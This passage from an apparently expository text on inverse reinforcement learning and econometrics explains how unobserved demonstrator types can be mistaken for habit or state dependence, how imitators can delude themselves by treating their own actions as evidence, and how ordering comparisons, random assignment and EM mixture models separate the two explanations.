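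The same problem arises if an employer enrolls all new staff in option 1 by default and the model counts enrollment as a past choice. The model will then predict that 82 percent stay. Many of them might stay because leaving takes effort or because they forget, but that would be a real effect of the default, and the pooled choices of people who picked for themselves cannot show how large it is.

The same mistake can occur with places. In the example of drivers and country lanes, a delivery company that sent its drivers to rural junctions at random would expect 69 percent of them to take a lane, but only half would.

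Real populations usually have some true state dependence, so the error is rarely total, but it can still be large enough to change a decision. Heckman's estimates for older women suggest that a government-funded year of work could look well worth its cost in the model without unobserved heterogeneity, but not in the model he preferred.

Estimates of how much people benefit are even less reliable than predictions of what they do. With option 0 anchored at zero, state 1 is worth 1.52 more than state 0 in the fitted model, so the analyst would count a lasting gain for everyone the requirement moves to state 1. If the analyst instead explains the same choices by a bonus for repetition, the two states have equal value and the gain disappears. Each real type also places equal value on the two states, but the pooled probabilities give no reason to prefer the repetition explanation.

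### An agent that maximizes the reward

IRL researchers often recover a reward to train an agent on it. Suppose a company trains an assistant to choose between the two options for each user by maximizing the recovered reward, without random shocks.

After a 1, choosing option 1 forever earns 0.15 a period, compared with zero for option 0. After a 0, switching to option 1 immediately loses 2.88. Staying there afterwards is worth $0.15/(1-0.9) \approx 1.52$, or 1.36 after one period's discounting, which is too little to offset the loss. The assistant therefore repeats whichever choice it starts from forever. Neither a different discount factor nor reward shaping changes this.

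If the assistant starts from the user's own last choice, it settles on the option that suits the user's type for 90 percent of users. The other 10 percent happened to make an unusual choice just before the assistant took over, and the assistant keeps repeating that choice permanently, so they lose 2.20 every period by their own rewards. If the assistant instead starts from a choice assigned at random, or from the same factory setting for everyone, it settles on the suitable option for only half the users.

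Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the records contain only people who reached their state by choosing it. On new records from the same population, the assistant's choice matches the user's 82 percent of the time, and no rule based on the last choice alone can do better. The company would learn of the failure only after deployment. If it then added the assistant's choices to its data and fitted the reward again, the state would seem to matter even more, because the assistant never switches.

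Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found a comparable failure in simulated robots. In one task, an expert that knows which way an ant-like robot is facing steers it through a maze. The imitator doesn't know the robot's direction but can see a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but when the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass turns into walls. Across the tasks, methods that ignored the hidden causes almost never succeeded. The paper's own methods, which use a diagram of what causes what to exclude variables like the compass, achieved about 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average.

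Excluding the misleading variable works in the maze because the robot's position and joint angles still provide most of the information the imitator needs. It would not help the assistant, because without the last choice in its state, the assistant would have no information about the user's type and could only pick an option at random.

### Imitators that learn from their own actions

Conditioning on more history seems to be a better solution, as long as the user made all the choices in it. The majority of a user's last three choices suits their type 97 percent of the time, and longer records are even more accurate. A policy that conditions on the whole history could therefore infer the user's type and act as that type would. But once the policy starts to act, the history also includes the policy's own choices.

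Suppose an imitator has learned to predict sequences of choices in the two-type example perfectly, and acts by sampling from its own predictions. With no history, it picks an option at random, say option 1. It then treats this choice as if a demonstrator had made it, so it assigns probability 0.9 to the user being the 0.9 type. If it chooses 1 again, that probability rises to 0.988. It soon assigns nearly all probability to one type, although its only evidence is its own choices. These choices look exactly like those of a real person, including the long runs that the pooled policy fails to reproduce, but that person is a random member of the population and has the same type as the user only half the time.

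Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator trained on the expert's record opens a box at random. The expert's box always contained the prize, so the imitator is certain that its own box does too, when the true chance is one half.

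The solution is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what the expert knew. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the imitator's action and $o$ what it observes afterwards. The mistaken and correct beliefs are

$$P(\theta\,|\,a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a|\theta)\,P(o|\theta,a), \qquad P(\theta\,|\,do(a),o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o|\theta,a).$$

The factor $P(a|\theta)$, the expert's probability of taking action $a$, belongs in the formula only if the expert took $a$. The imitator can still learn from the results of its own actions.

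Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Over twenty rounds, an imitator that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions moved toward the best machine in all three.

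Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the result. Each time the deluded imitator plays a machine, its own action multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only three, so they still double, and the imitator becomes more confident in a machine that has just failed to pay out.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem while varying how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong. When the deluded imitator failed, it kept repeating its random first choice and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps. A small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. This makes sense if the outcome depends on whether the false evidence from the imitator's actions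 outweighs the true evidence from the feedback. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback was informative.

They also tested robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Behavioral cloning, which learns to predict the expert's recorded actions, performed worse when it could see the last five steps. DAgger, a method in which the imitator acts and the expert then labels what it should have done, did not decline sharply. Swamy and colleagues prove that algorithms that practice in the environment can eventually match the expert if the history reveals the hidden fact and the imitator can recover from early mistakes. Their result covers maximum entropy IRL and GAIL only when they compare whole histories, which the usual versions do not.

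*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a practical training method. The imitator first acts without knowing the hidden fact, building up a history. An expert who knows the fact then takes over, and the imitator learns to predict the expert's actions from its own history. If a prize is behind one of three doors and the imitator has already tried the first, the expert's demonstrations always lead to the second or third, so the imitator learns not to try the first again. Across 11 environments, this method earned about twice the return of other methods for the same amount of exploration. Standard DAgger, which corrects single steps, did worse than cloning in these experiments, so practice alone was not enough. In theory, the method's extra error grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the extra error of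 an imitator trained on a fixed data set can grow with the square of that number.

Imitators can also repeat themselves for other reasons. *MOON* (2026) examines navigation policies that keep going the wrong way after a mistake. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the visual history with copies of the current image or with noise, so misreading the past cannot be the main cause. Other imitators have the opposite problem, in that their actions are too weakly linked to the ones before. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a robot's last action predicts its next one. The link was stronger in older regression-based policies than in the human demonstrations, but much weaker in newer diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise.

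Language models are also trained to continue text that other people wrote, and Ortega and colleagues expected them to mistake their own words for evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. A plausible reason is that text containing mistakes usually has a careless author. Models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. In Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues' *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a small model chose the most frequent action in its context 96 percent of the time, even when that action earned little reward. A larger model did so only 14 percent of the time. Self-delusion is therefore not inevitable in models trained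 on other people's behavior, although neither experiment tests whether hidden differences between authors cause it.

The training methods that prevent self-delusion need either an expert who can respond to what the imitator does or an environment in which the imitator can practice. Ortega and colleagues regard the case with only recorded demonstrations as an open problem, and a larger data set does not solve it. When the imitator departs from one recording, the analyst cannot continue with another that begins the same way, because it may come from a demonstrator of a different type. With only recordings, the imitator therefore needs explicit assumptions about the hidden variable. If an analyst has already estimated the types, the assistant can update its beliefs about a user from the user's choices and ignore its own.

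## What data can tell the two explanations apart

To avoid these errors, an analyst needs data in which sorting and a true effect of the state would look different. Many data sets do not meet this condition, including some that record how often each person did something.

### Counts are not enough

The problem first arose in research on accidents. Some people have many more accidents than others, either because one accident makes another more likely or because some people are always more accident-prone. Heckman reports that early researchers tried and failed to tell these explanations apart by counting each person's accidents. He cites Feller (1943) and Bates and Neyman (1951) as the seminal work on the problem, and says Bates and Neyman showed that distinguishing the explanations requires a record of each person's events over time.

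Suppose that in one year half of a company's drivers have no accident, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. Fixed differences between drivers could produce these counts if each driver had a constant accident rate and the rates followed an exponential distribution with a mean of one accident a year. But the counts would be the same if every driver instead started the year with a rate of 0.69 and each accident raised that driver's rate by another 0.69.

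The dates of the accidents would differ, however. If rates are constant, half of the drivers who had exactly one accident had it in the first six months. If each accident raises the rate, only 41 percent did, because drivers who had an early accident were more likely to have a second one and so leave this group. The analyst would still have to rule out other reasons for accidents to happen late in the year, such as autumn weather.

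### Comparing people with themselves

An analyst can distinguish the two explanations using one person's record, if it is long enough. Heckman suggests estimating a woman's probability of working at different stages of her life. If the probability stays the same, there is no evidence that working affects it. The analyst can also check whether she is more likely to work after a year when she worked than after a year when she didn't. Differences between people cannot distort either test, because each compares a woman only with herself.

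Most surveys follow people for only a few years, and short records create a different error. Suppose someone with no habit happens to choose option 1 in two years out of four. The choice after a 1 must be one of the other three, only one of which is a 1, while the choice after a 0 is one of three that include two 1s. Compared with their own average, this person therefore seems to avoid repeating choices.

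Adding more people does not help, because each new person adds another short record and another unknown type. Econometricians call this the incidental parameters problem, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues trace it to a 1948 paper by Neyman and Scott. In most discrete choice models, an analyst who estimates each person's type from a few choices will also misestimate the effect of past choices, no matter how many people are in the sample.

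### The order of choices

Comparing the order of choices avoids having to estimate anyone's type. If a person chooses option 1 with a fixed probability $p$ in every period, a history of $T$ choices that contains $k$ 1s has probability

$$p^k(1-p)^{T-k},$$

whatever order the choices come in. Averaging over any mix of types does not change this. If types are fixed and past choices have no effect, all histories with the same number of 1s must therefore be equally common.

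The pooled model, which treats everyone as the same kind of person, with a habit, makes a very different prediction. The table shows how many people out of 10,000 would have each four-period history with two 1s.

| History | Two-type example | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 81 | 605 |
| 1100 | 81 | 605 |
| 0110 | 81 | 133 |
| 1001 | 81 | 133 |
| 0101 | 81 | 29 |
| 1010 | 81 | 29 |

Under the pooled model, 0011 should be about 21 times as common as 0101, so four choices per person are enough to reject the model even though it fits every single-step frequency.

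This test requires no assumption about how types are distributed or what kind of shocks people receive. But it cannot detect a real effect of past choices when they all contribute equally, as in the urn scheme where every draw adds another ball of the drawn color.

### Measuring the effect without knowing the types

If the last choice affects the next one, most comparisons between histories depend on people's types. In the dynamic logit model, where $\alpha_i$ is a person's type and $\gamma$ is the effect of the last choice, a few comparisons do not depend on $\alpha_i$.

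Take four consecutive choices that start with $a$ and end with $b$, with one 0 and one 1 in between. Given the first choice, the probability that the person continues with 0, 1, $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_i+\gamma a}}\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{1+e^{\alpha_i}}\cdot\frac{e^{b(\alpha_i+\gamma)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i+\gamma}},$$

and the probability of 1, 0, $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+\gamma a}}{1+e^{\alpha_i+\gamma a}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_i+\gamma}}\cdot\frac{e^{b\alpha_i}}{1+e^{\alpha_i}}.$$

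The three denominators are the same in both expressions, although they come in a different order. Both numerators also contain $\alpha_i$ the same number of times. Dividing one probability by the other therefore removes the type completely:

$$\log\frac{P(a,0,1,b)}{P(a,1,0,b)} = \gamma(b-a).$$

For histories that start with 0 and end with 1, the log of the ratio of the frequency of 0011 to that of 0101 is $\gamma$. Comparing 1100 with 1010 in the same way also gives $\gamma$, which provides a check on the model. If the first and last choices are the same, two histories that differ only in the order of the middle two choices are equally common at any $\gamma$, so comparing them gives no information about it. Bartolucci and Nigro credit this result to Chamberlain (1985).

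Suppose that choosing option 1 doubles everyone's odds of choosing it again. After a 0, the keen type has odds of 9 to 1 in favor of option 1 and the reluctant type has odds of 1 to 9. After a 1, the odds are 18 to 1 and 2 to 9. Among keen people who start with 0, 8.5 percent continue with 0, 1, 1 and 4.3 percent with 1, 0, 1. Among reluctant people who start with 0, the figures are 1.6 and 0.8 percent. The ratio of the first share to the second is two for each type, so it is also two for any mixture of them. If half the people belong to each type, an analyst who ignored types would conclude that choosing option 1 multiplies the odds of choosing it again by about 38.

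The analyst does not need to know how people came to make their first choice, because the comparison holds that choice fixed. This matters for surveys that begin after people have already sorted themselves.

The main drawback is that few people provide any information. In the two-type example, only 324 people in 10,000 have one of the four useful histories, so a survey of 1,000 people would depend on about 32 of its respondents. The margin of error for $\gamma$ would be about 0.7 either way. That is precise enough to reject the pooled estimate of 3.03, but not to distinguish a modest habit from none. The more extreme people's preferences are, the fewer of them will have useful histories.

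Measured variables further reduce the number of usable histories. Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000) extended the method to include them, but the comparison is exact only for people whose measured circumstances are the same in the last two periods. If a variable such as income never takes the same value twice, the analyst gives more weight to people for whom it changed little. Bartolucci and Nigro instead replaced the dynamic logit model with a close approximation in which the analyst needs to hold fixed only the first choice and the number of 1s. This lets more histories contribute, and in their simulations the estimates were usually more precise than Honoré and Kyriazidou's.

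The exact cancellation also depends on the logit form. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite Chamberlain's proof that, in a common class of panel models with bounded explanatory variables, an analyst can recover the effects exactly only if the shocks are logistic. Heckman's probit model does not meet this condition. The simpler test for whether any effect exists does not require logistic shocks.

The derivation also assumes that $\gamma$ is the same for everyone. If some people form habits more easily than others, the ratio of 0011 to 0101 is an average of their individual multipliers, with more weight on people who switch often. The ratio still equals one if nobody's choice depends on their previous one.

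### People who look ahead

The problem seems harder when people plan ahead, because a person's type then affects the future value of an action as well as its immediate reward. Suppose people plan ahead in the example where option 1 doubles the odds, and the stated odds already reflect this. State 1 is then worth 0.64 more than state 0 to the keen type but only 0.10 more to the reluctant type, who will seldom use it, and the analyst knows neither figure.

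Aguirregabiria and colleagues show that this does not matter when the last choice is the only state. The log-odds of choosing option 1 become

$$\alpha_i + \beta_i\left[V_i(1)-V_i(0)\right] + \gamma y_{i,t-1}.$$

The future term differs between people, but it does not depend on the previous choice, so it cancels along with $\alpha_i$. The analyst can again recover $\gamma$ by comparing 0011 with 0101, without solving the soft Bellman equation or knowing anyone's discount factor. In the two-type example, this method would correctly find that the entry and exit costs sum to zero.

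The cancellation fails if the reward also depends on time spent in the state, as when firms become more profitable with experience. A firm with the history 0011 ends with two years of experience, and one with 0101 ends with one. The second year is worth more to a firm that expects to stay in the market, so the ratio of the two histories' probabilities depends on the firm's type. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that no comparison of this kind can then recover the effect of experience or the cost of entry. If firms ignored the future, the analyst could recover the effect of each year of experience.

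The analyst can still recover part of the effect of experience if experience stops mattering after a certain number of years. For example, if a second year in the market raises profits and later years add nothing, the analyst can compare firms with the histories 010111 and 011011. Both groups enter twice and spend four years in the market, but they divide those years differently between the two stays. The log of the ratio of their frequencies gives the extra profit from the second year. In general, the method recovers only the last increase before profits level off. Finding when they level off requires records more than twice as long as the period over which experience matters.

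Aguirregabiria and colleagues tested this approach on simulated records of 1,000 buses. Maintenance costs rose with the engine's age for three years, and the cost of a new engine varied from bus to bus. The true value of the maintenance parameter was 1, and their estimates averaged between 0.99 and 1.01. When they ignored the differences between buses, the estimates averaged 0.54 to 0.62. Part of this gap arises because the two estimators measure costs on different scales. The gap is in the same direction as the downward bias that sorting causes in hazards.

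The method was also applied to Rust's real buses, but there was too little data to learn much. Only 59 of the 104 buses ever received a new engine, and a bus that kept its engine throughout has no other ordering of decisions to compare with. The estimated rise in maintenance costs was 1.70, several times the conventional estimates, with a standard error of 1.02. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result neither confirms nor refutes Rust's suspicion that buses differ in lasting ways.

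### When circumstances respond to choices

In IRL, the state is usually a place or a situation rather than the last choice itself. Past choices affect which situations people reach, and Honoré and Kyriazidou's extension does not allow for this. Shin (2025), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, does. In Shin's model, the log-odds of choosing option 1 are

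$$\alpha_i + \gamma y_{i,t-1} + \kappa x_{it},$$

where $x_{it}$ describes the person's present circumstances and $\kappa$ is their effect. Those circumstances depend on the previous circumstances and the previous choice. The way they do so can differ from person to person, and can be related to type.

The analyst can still recover $\gamma$ from as few as four choices, for example by comparing 0011 with 0101 among people whose circumstances stayed the same. But this method cannot recover $\kappa$, however long the record is. To remove each person's unknown pattern of changing circumstances, the analyst must compare histories with the same transitions. Those histories also have the same number of 1s chosen in each circumstance, which is the only thing that could have been used to recover $\kappa$. For a version of the model without $\gamma$, Shin proves that no other method can recover $\kappa$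 from the probabilities of the observed histories.

The analyst can recover $\kappa$ if circumstances depend only on the last choice, as in the example of country lanes and highways, where the road a driver takes determines the chance of reaching a rural junction next. Suppose two groups of drivers have just taken a lane. The first group reaches a rural junction and takes a lane, then reaches an urban junction and takes a highway. The second group reaches an urban junction and takes a lane, then reaches a rural junction and takes a highway. Both groups go from a lane to each type of junction once, and both choose one lane and one highway, so the groups must be equally large if location has no effect on anyone's choice. The pooled model instead predicts that the first group will be five times as large as the second.

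On a real road network, the next junction also depends on the present one. If all drivers face the same transition probabilities, as IRL usually assumes, the analyst can estimate these and correct for them. But for a driver who looks ahead, the future value of each road depends on both the driver's type and the present location, so the type generally no longer cancels, just as it did not for firms that gain experience.

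### What these comparisons cannot reveal

Because these methods cancel out demonstrators' types, they cannot recover any type's preferences. They also cancel the effects of measured traits that never change, such as education in adults. An analyst who finds that $\gamma$ is zero learns that the reward should not depend on the last choice, but not what the reward is.

Many policy questions depend on the answer. In the two-type example, the permanent bonus described earlier raises the share choosing option 1 from 50 to only 60 percent, because most people's preferences are too strong for it to overcome. If everyone instead chose option 1 with probability 0.5, the same bonus would raise the share to 73 percent. The previous choice has no effect on the next one in either population, so the ordering comparison gives the same result in both.

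Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that analysts who want to predict the effects of new policies must recover the distribution of types of demonstrator. Short records limit how much they can learn about this distribution. Four choices between two options can produce only 16 histories, so the frequencies of those histories cannot determine the shares of more than 16 types. Analysts can assume a small number of types and estimate their shares and rewards, or accept a range of possible answers.

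### Types that drift

All the ordering comparisons assume that types are fixed. Suppose again that one person in ten switches type between periods and that past choices have no effect. People with the history 0011 may have changed type once, halfway through, while people with 0101 must have changed type several times or made some unusual choices. The history 0011 is therefore 2.9 times as common as 0101, and the analyst would report a $\gamma$ of 1.06. This is less than half of the 2.26 that the pooled model gives for the same population, but all of it is spurious.

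Comparing the two estimates of $\gamma$ does not reveal the mistake, because 1100 is also 2.9 times as common as 1010 and so the estimates agree. Longer records allow better checks. If types are fixed and only the previous choice matters, 010100 and 010010 must be equally common, because they have the same first and last choices, the same number of 1s and no consecutive 1s. If types drift, 010100 is more common because its 1s are closer together. In this example the difference is only 6 percent, which an ordinary survey could not detect.

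Heckman found evidence that married women's circumstances drift, so an analyst who saw more 0011 than 0101 histories in their employment records could not conclude from this alone that working affects later employment.

### Assigning the starting state at random

An experimenter can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to start in state 0 or state 1. Each state then contains the same mix of types, apart from chance, so any difference in what the two groups choose next must be an effect of the state. This works whether types are fixed or drifting, and it doesn't require the logit form or a record of earlier choices.

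In the two-type example, half of those assigned to each state would choose option 1 next. If choosing option 1 doubled the odds of choosing it again, as in the earlier example, 56 percent of those assigned to state 1 would choose it, and 50 percent of those assigned to state 0. In ordinary records of the same population, 87 percent would choose option 1 after a 1 and 15 percent after a 0, and nearly all of that difference comes from sorting.

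Once people choose for themselves, they begin to sort again, so the experimenter must measure later effects by comparing the groups as originally assigned, rather than the people now in each state. The same applies if some people refuse their assignment.

Being assigned to a state may affect later behavior differently from choosing it. Someone whose employer places them in a pension plan has not compared the alternatives or gone through the trouble of enrolling, and either experience might have affected what they did later. An experiment that assigns people to a state measures the effect of being put there, which is the right quantity for predicting what a mandate or a default would do, but it may differ from the effect of a voluntary choice.

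Random assignment can also help with longer records in which circumstances respond to choices. Shin shows that the analyst can recover $\kappa$ if people's starting circumstances and choices are unrelated to their types and to how their circumstances change. Randomizing both would ensure this. Shin's method also requires a separate estimate of the probability of each starting condition, which an experimenter would already know.

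### What demonstration data should record

IRL data sets would need more than the usual states, actions and next states. The most basic addition is an identifier that links all the steps taken by the same demonstrator. It can be a random code, because the analyst does not need to know who the person is. The code should stay the same across trajectories (separate recorded runs of a task). If each trip or session gets a new code, the analyst can compare the order of choices within a session, but cannot tell whether a driver who took lanes on Monday is the one who took highways on Tuesday.

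The data should also include several trajectories from each person, with the steps in order and dated. The simplest ordering comparison needs at least four consecutive choices. Longer records supply more useful histories and make it possible to check for drift. They also make it easier to see how the same person behaves in different states, and how much that behavior varies when the person returns to the same state.

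Large state spaces make exact comparisons difficult, because two people seldom pass through the same states in a different order. A worldwide road network has far too many stretches, so an analyst would have to group them into a few kinds, such as lanes and highways, and assume that differences within each kind do not matter. Having many actions also causes a computational problem. Aguirregabiria and colleagues calculate that six options allow about 8,000 histories over five periods, but more than 60 million over ten. They suggest cutting long records into shorter ones, which keeps the estimates valid but makes them less precise.

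Finally, some trajectories should begin in states that the demonstrator did not choose. This is often easier to arrange for demonstrations than for surveys of people's lives. A researcher can start each run of a driving simulator at a random junction, and a delivery company can assign some routes by lottery. The data set should record which starting states were random, because a dispatcher who gives drivers the routes they like sorts them just as their own choices would. If the same driver starts some runs in the country and others in town, the analyst can compare that driver's first choices in the two places over repeated runs to see whether the place makes a difference.

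## Estimating the types together with their rewards

Ordering comparisons cancel out the types, so an analyst who needs to know how common each type is and what people of that type want must use another method. If the records link each person's choices, the analyst can estimate both at once by assuming that each person has the same type throughout their history.

### One type for each history

Let $\nu_\theta(s_1)$ be the probability that a person of type $\theta$ is in state $s_1$ when the record begins. In a form equivalent to the one that Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) give in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, the probability of one person's record is

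$$L_i = \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\nu_\theta(s_1)\,\pi_\theta(a_1|s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

This is the mixture likelihood. It multiplies the probabilities of one type's recorded actions across periods, then averages the products over types. The pooled likelihood averages first and then multiplies, because the pooled probability $\pi(a|s)$ it uses in each period is already an average over the types found in state $s$. In effect, it replaces the person every period with someone drawn at random from the people in the same state.

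In the two-type example, the mixture model gives four 1s in a row a probability of 0.328, while the pooled model gives 0.276. Each model has three unknowns, so neither is more flexible. The mixture's unknowns are the share of the first type and a choice probability for each type, and the pooled model's are the probability of starting with a 1 and a choice probability for each state. With four choices from each of 1,000 people, the mixture's log-likelihood is higher by about 168 on average, which is far too much to be due to chance.

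Each type has its own reward. When people look ahead, the soft Bellman equation turns that reward into the choice probabilities $\pi_\theta$, so the analyst does not choose them freely. The analyst looks for the rewards and type shares that make the observed records most likely.

### What shape the types take

The analyst must also decide what types there could be. Estimates from unemployment spells are sensitive to this decision because differences between types and duration dependence can both explain the falling hazard. An analyst who assumes a distribution with few slow leavers has to attribute more of the fall to time spent unemployed.

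Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, explain how to estimate the distribution from the data instead, using Singer and Heckman's estimator. Suppose a person's hazard is the product of a personal multiplier $z$, an effect $\phi(x)$ of measured variables, and a baseline hazard that accumulates to $Z(t)$ by time $t$. Given a guess at $\phi$ and $Z$, the analyst converts each spell of length $t$ into a rescaled length $t^* = Z(t)\phi(x)$. On this time scale, a person with multiplier $z$ leaves at the constant rate $z$. The analyst then finds the distribution of $z$ that makes the rescaled spells most likely, re-estimates $\phi$ and $Z$ given that distribution, and repeats.

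The best distribution at each step is always a finite set of mass points, which are a few distinct values of $z$, each with its own share of people. If all the spells are complete, these values lie between one over the longest rescaled spell and one over the shortest. The estimation determines the number of points, which is usually no more than four or five. Many analysts instead fix it at two or fewer in advance, according to *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*.

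Singer and Heckman applied their estimator to a sample of unemployed workers. Its results agreed with standard job-search theory, while those from conventional estimators did not. This is encouraging, but the theory might not describe those workers. Simulations provide a better test because the true values are known. In simulations, the estimator recovered the effects of time and of measured variables well but estimated the distribution of types poorly. It still predicted how long spells would last, even in new samples where the measured variable averaged 10 instead of 0.

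The method is therefore better at removing the influence of types than at describing them. Heckman and Taber conclude that assuming the wrong distribution of types does little harm as long as the assumed distribution is flexible. A distribution with five mass points has nine adjustable numbers, five values and four shares. But large samples may be necessary. In one duration model, depending on how the types are distributed, the error may shrink only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the sample size, so that going from a thousand people to a million would only halve it.

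### Finding the types one round at a time

Maximizing the mixture likelihood directly is hard because the rewards of all the types appear inside the same sum. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm instead alternates between two easier steps.

The E-step takes the current guesses as correct and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type:

$$q_i(\theta) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,\nu_\theta(s_{i1})\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it})}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu(\theta')\,\nu_{\theta'}(s_{i1})\prod_t \pi_{\theta'}(a_{it}|s_{it})}.$$

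The transition probabilities cancel if they are the same for every type. In the M-step, the new share of each type is the average of $q_i(\theta)$ over everyone in the data. The new reward for type $\theta$ is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_i q_i(\theta)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it}).$$

This is an ordinary single-reward estimation in which each person's record is weighted by their probability of being that type. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, and no round can lower the likelihood.

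Suppose an analyst has four choices from each person in the two-type example. The analyst first guesses that the types are equally common and choose option 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For someone who chose 1, 1, 0, 1, the likelihood is $0.6^3 \times 0.4 = 0.0864$ under the first type and $0.4^3 \times 0.6 = 0.0384$ under the second. The E-step therefore gives this person a probability of 0.0864/0.1248, or 0.69, of being the first type. The table shows this probability for everyone, along with the values the algorithm eventually reaches.

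| Number of 1s in four choices | Share of people | Probability of first type, round 1 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.16 | 0.00 |

With these weights, the M-step raises the first type's probability of choosing option 1 from 0.6 to 0.75. The next two rounds raise it to 0.88 and then 0.90. Over the three rounds, the first type's reward for option 1 rises from 0.41 to 1.09, 1.98 and then 2.19, close to the true value of 2.20. The second type's reward for option 1 has the same size and the opposite sign throughout.

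That calculation assumed that neither type's choices depend on its previous choice, which an analyst would not know in advance. If the analyst estimates separate probabilities for each type after a 1 and after a 0, the same starting guess leads to a false entry cost of 2.58 for each type after one round, compared with 3.03 in the pooled model. The next two rounds reduce it to 2.40 and 2.11. The false cost shrinks only as the types separate, so an analyst who stops early will report an entry cost that further rounds would have removed.

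The result also depends on the starting guess. If both types start out identical, the E-step assigns every demonstrator the same type probabilities and the algorithm never leaves the pooled estimate. Even if the types start out different, it can settle on an answer that is better than any nearby one but not the best overall, so analysts usually try several starting points.

### Avoiding the Bellman equation

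When people look ahead, the M-step takes a lot of computation because the analyst has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for every type and every candidate reward. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed how to avoid this when everyone is alike. Observed choice probabilities contain information about future value, which is how the four-step procedure recovered a reward from the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18 without solving for a policy. Economists doubted that this could work with types because nobody observes a type's choice probabilities.

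Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, estimate those probabilities inside the EM algorithm. Their 2007 draft, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, sets out the steps. After the E-step, the analyst counts how often people in state $s$ took action $a$, weighting each person by their probability of being the type in question:

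$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{\sum_{i,t} q_i(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_{it}=s,\,a_{it}=a\}}{\sum_{i,t} q_i(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_{it}=s\}}.$$

The analyst uses these probabilities instead of solving the Bellman equation when estimating the rewards in the next round. The analyst can also update the probabilities using the choice probabilities that the latest rewards predict.

The savings are greatest when two different actions can soon lead to the same state. If Zurcher replaces a bus's engine next month, its mileage will be zero then, whether or not he also replaced it this month. Everything after that is the same on both paths and cancels from the comparison, so the analyst needs only the probability of replacement one month ahead. Similarly, a woman who works only this year has the same experience after three years as one who works only next year, and both spent the third year at home. The analyst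 can therefore compare working with staying home this year using choice probabilities for only the next two years.

Types can also change over time in this method, which is useful when people's circumstances change gradually, as those of the married women in Heckman's data seemed to. The analyst estimates the probability of switching from each type to each other type, and the E-step calculates type probabilities separately for each period. Fixed types are the special case in which nobody switches.

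Arcidiacono and Miller tested the method on simulated students deciding whether to stay in school and use drugs, and on simulated firms entering and leaving markets where unobserved demand changed over time. In the first case the estimates were similar to those from full maximum likelihood and nearly as precise. In the second the method also estimated the changes in demand precisely. Both tests used data generated from the fitted model, so they do not show how well the method separates drift from a true effect of past choices when the model is wrong.

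### Several rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

In the same year, *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to IRL. The E-step calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each of $K$ rewards, and the M-step runs an ordinary IRL algorithm on the weighted trajectories. The analyst has to specify $K$, know the transition probabilities and assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features.

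The result can also be used to choose actions for someone new. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to the new person's trajectory to get the probability of each type, averages the types' rewards with those probabilities as weights, and finds the best policy for the averaged reward. For a user with the history 1, 1, 0, 1 in the two-type example, the averaged reward of option 1 is 2.14, so an assistant would choose option 1. An assistant using the pooled reward could have kept choosing 0 forever after the user's single 0.

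Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assign rewards to trajectories rather than to people. One of their examples is a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting the next. This makes sense for goals that change between trips. For a lasting trait, it ignores that the same person made several trips, and a short trip may provide little evidence of type on its own. The analyst can fix this by treating all of one person's trajectories as a single history in the E-step.

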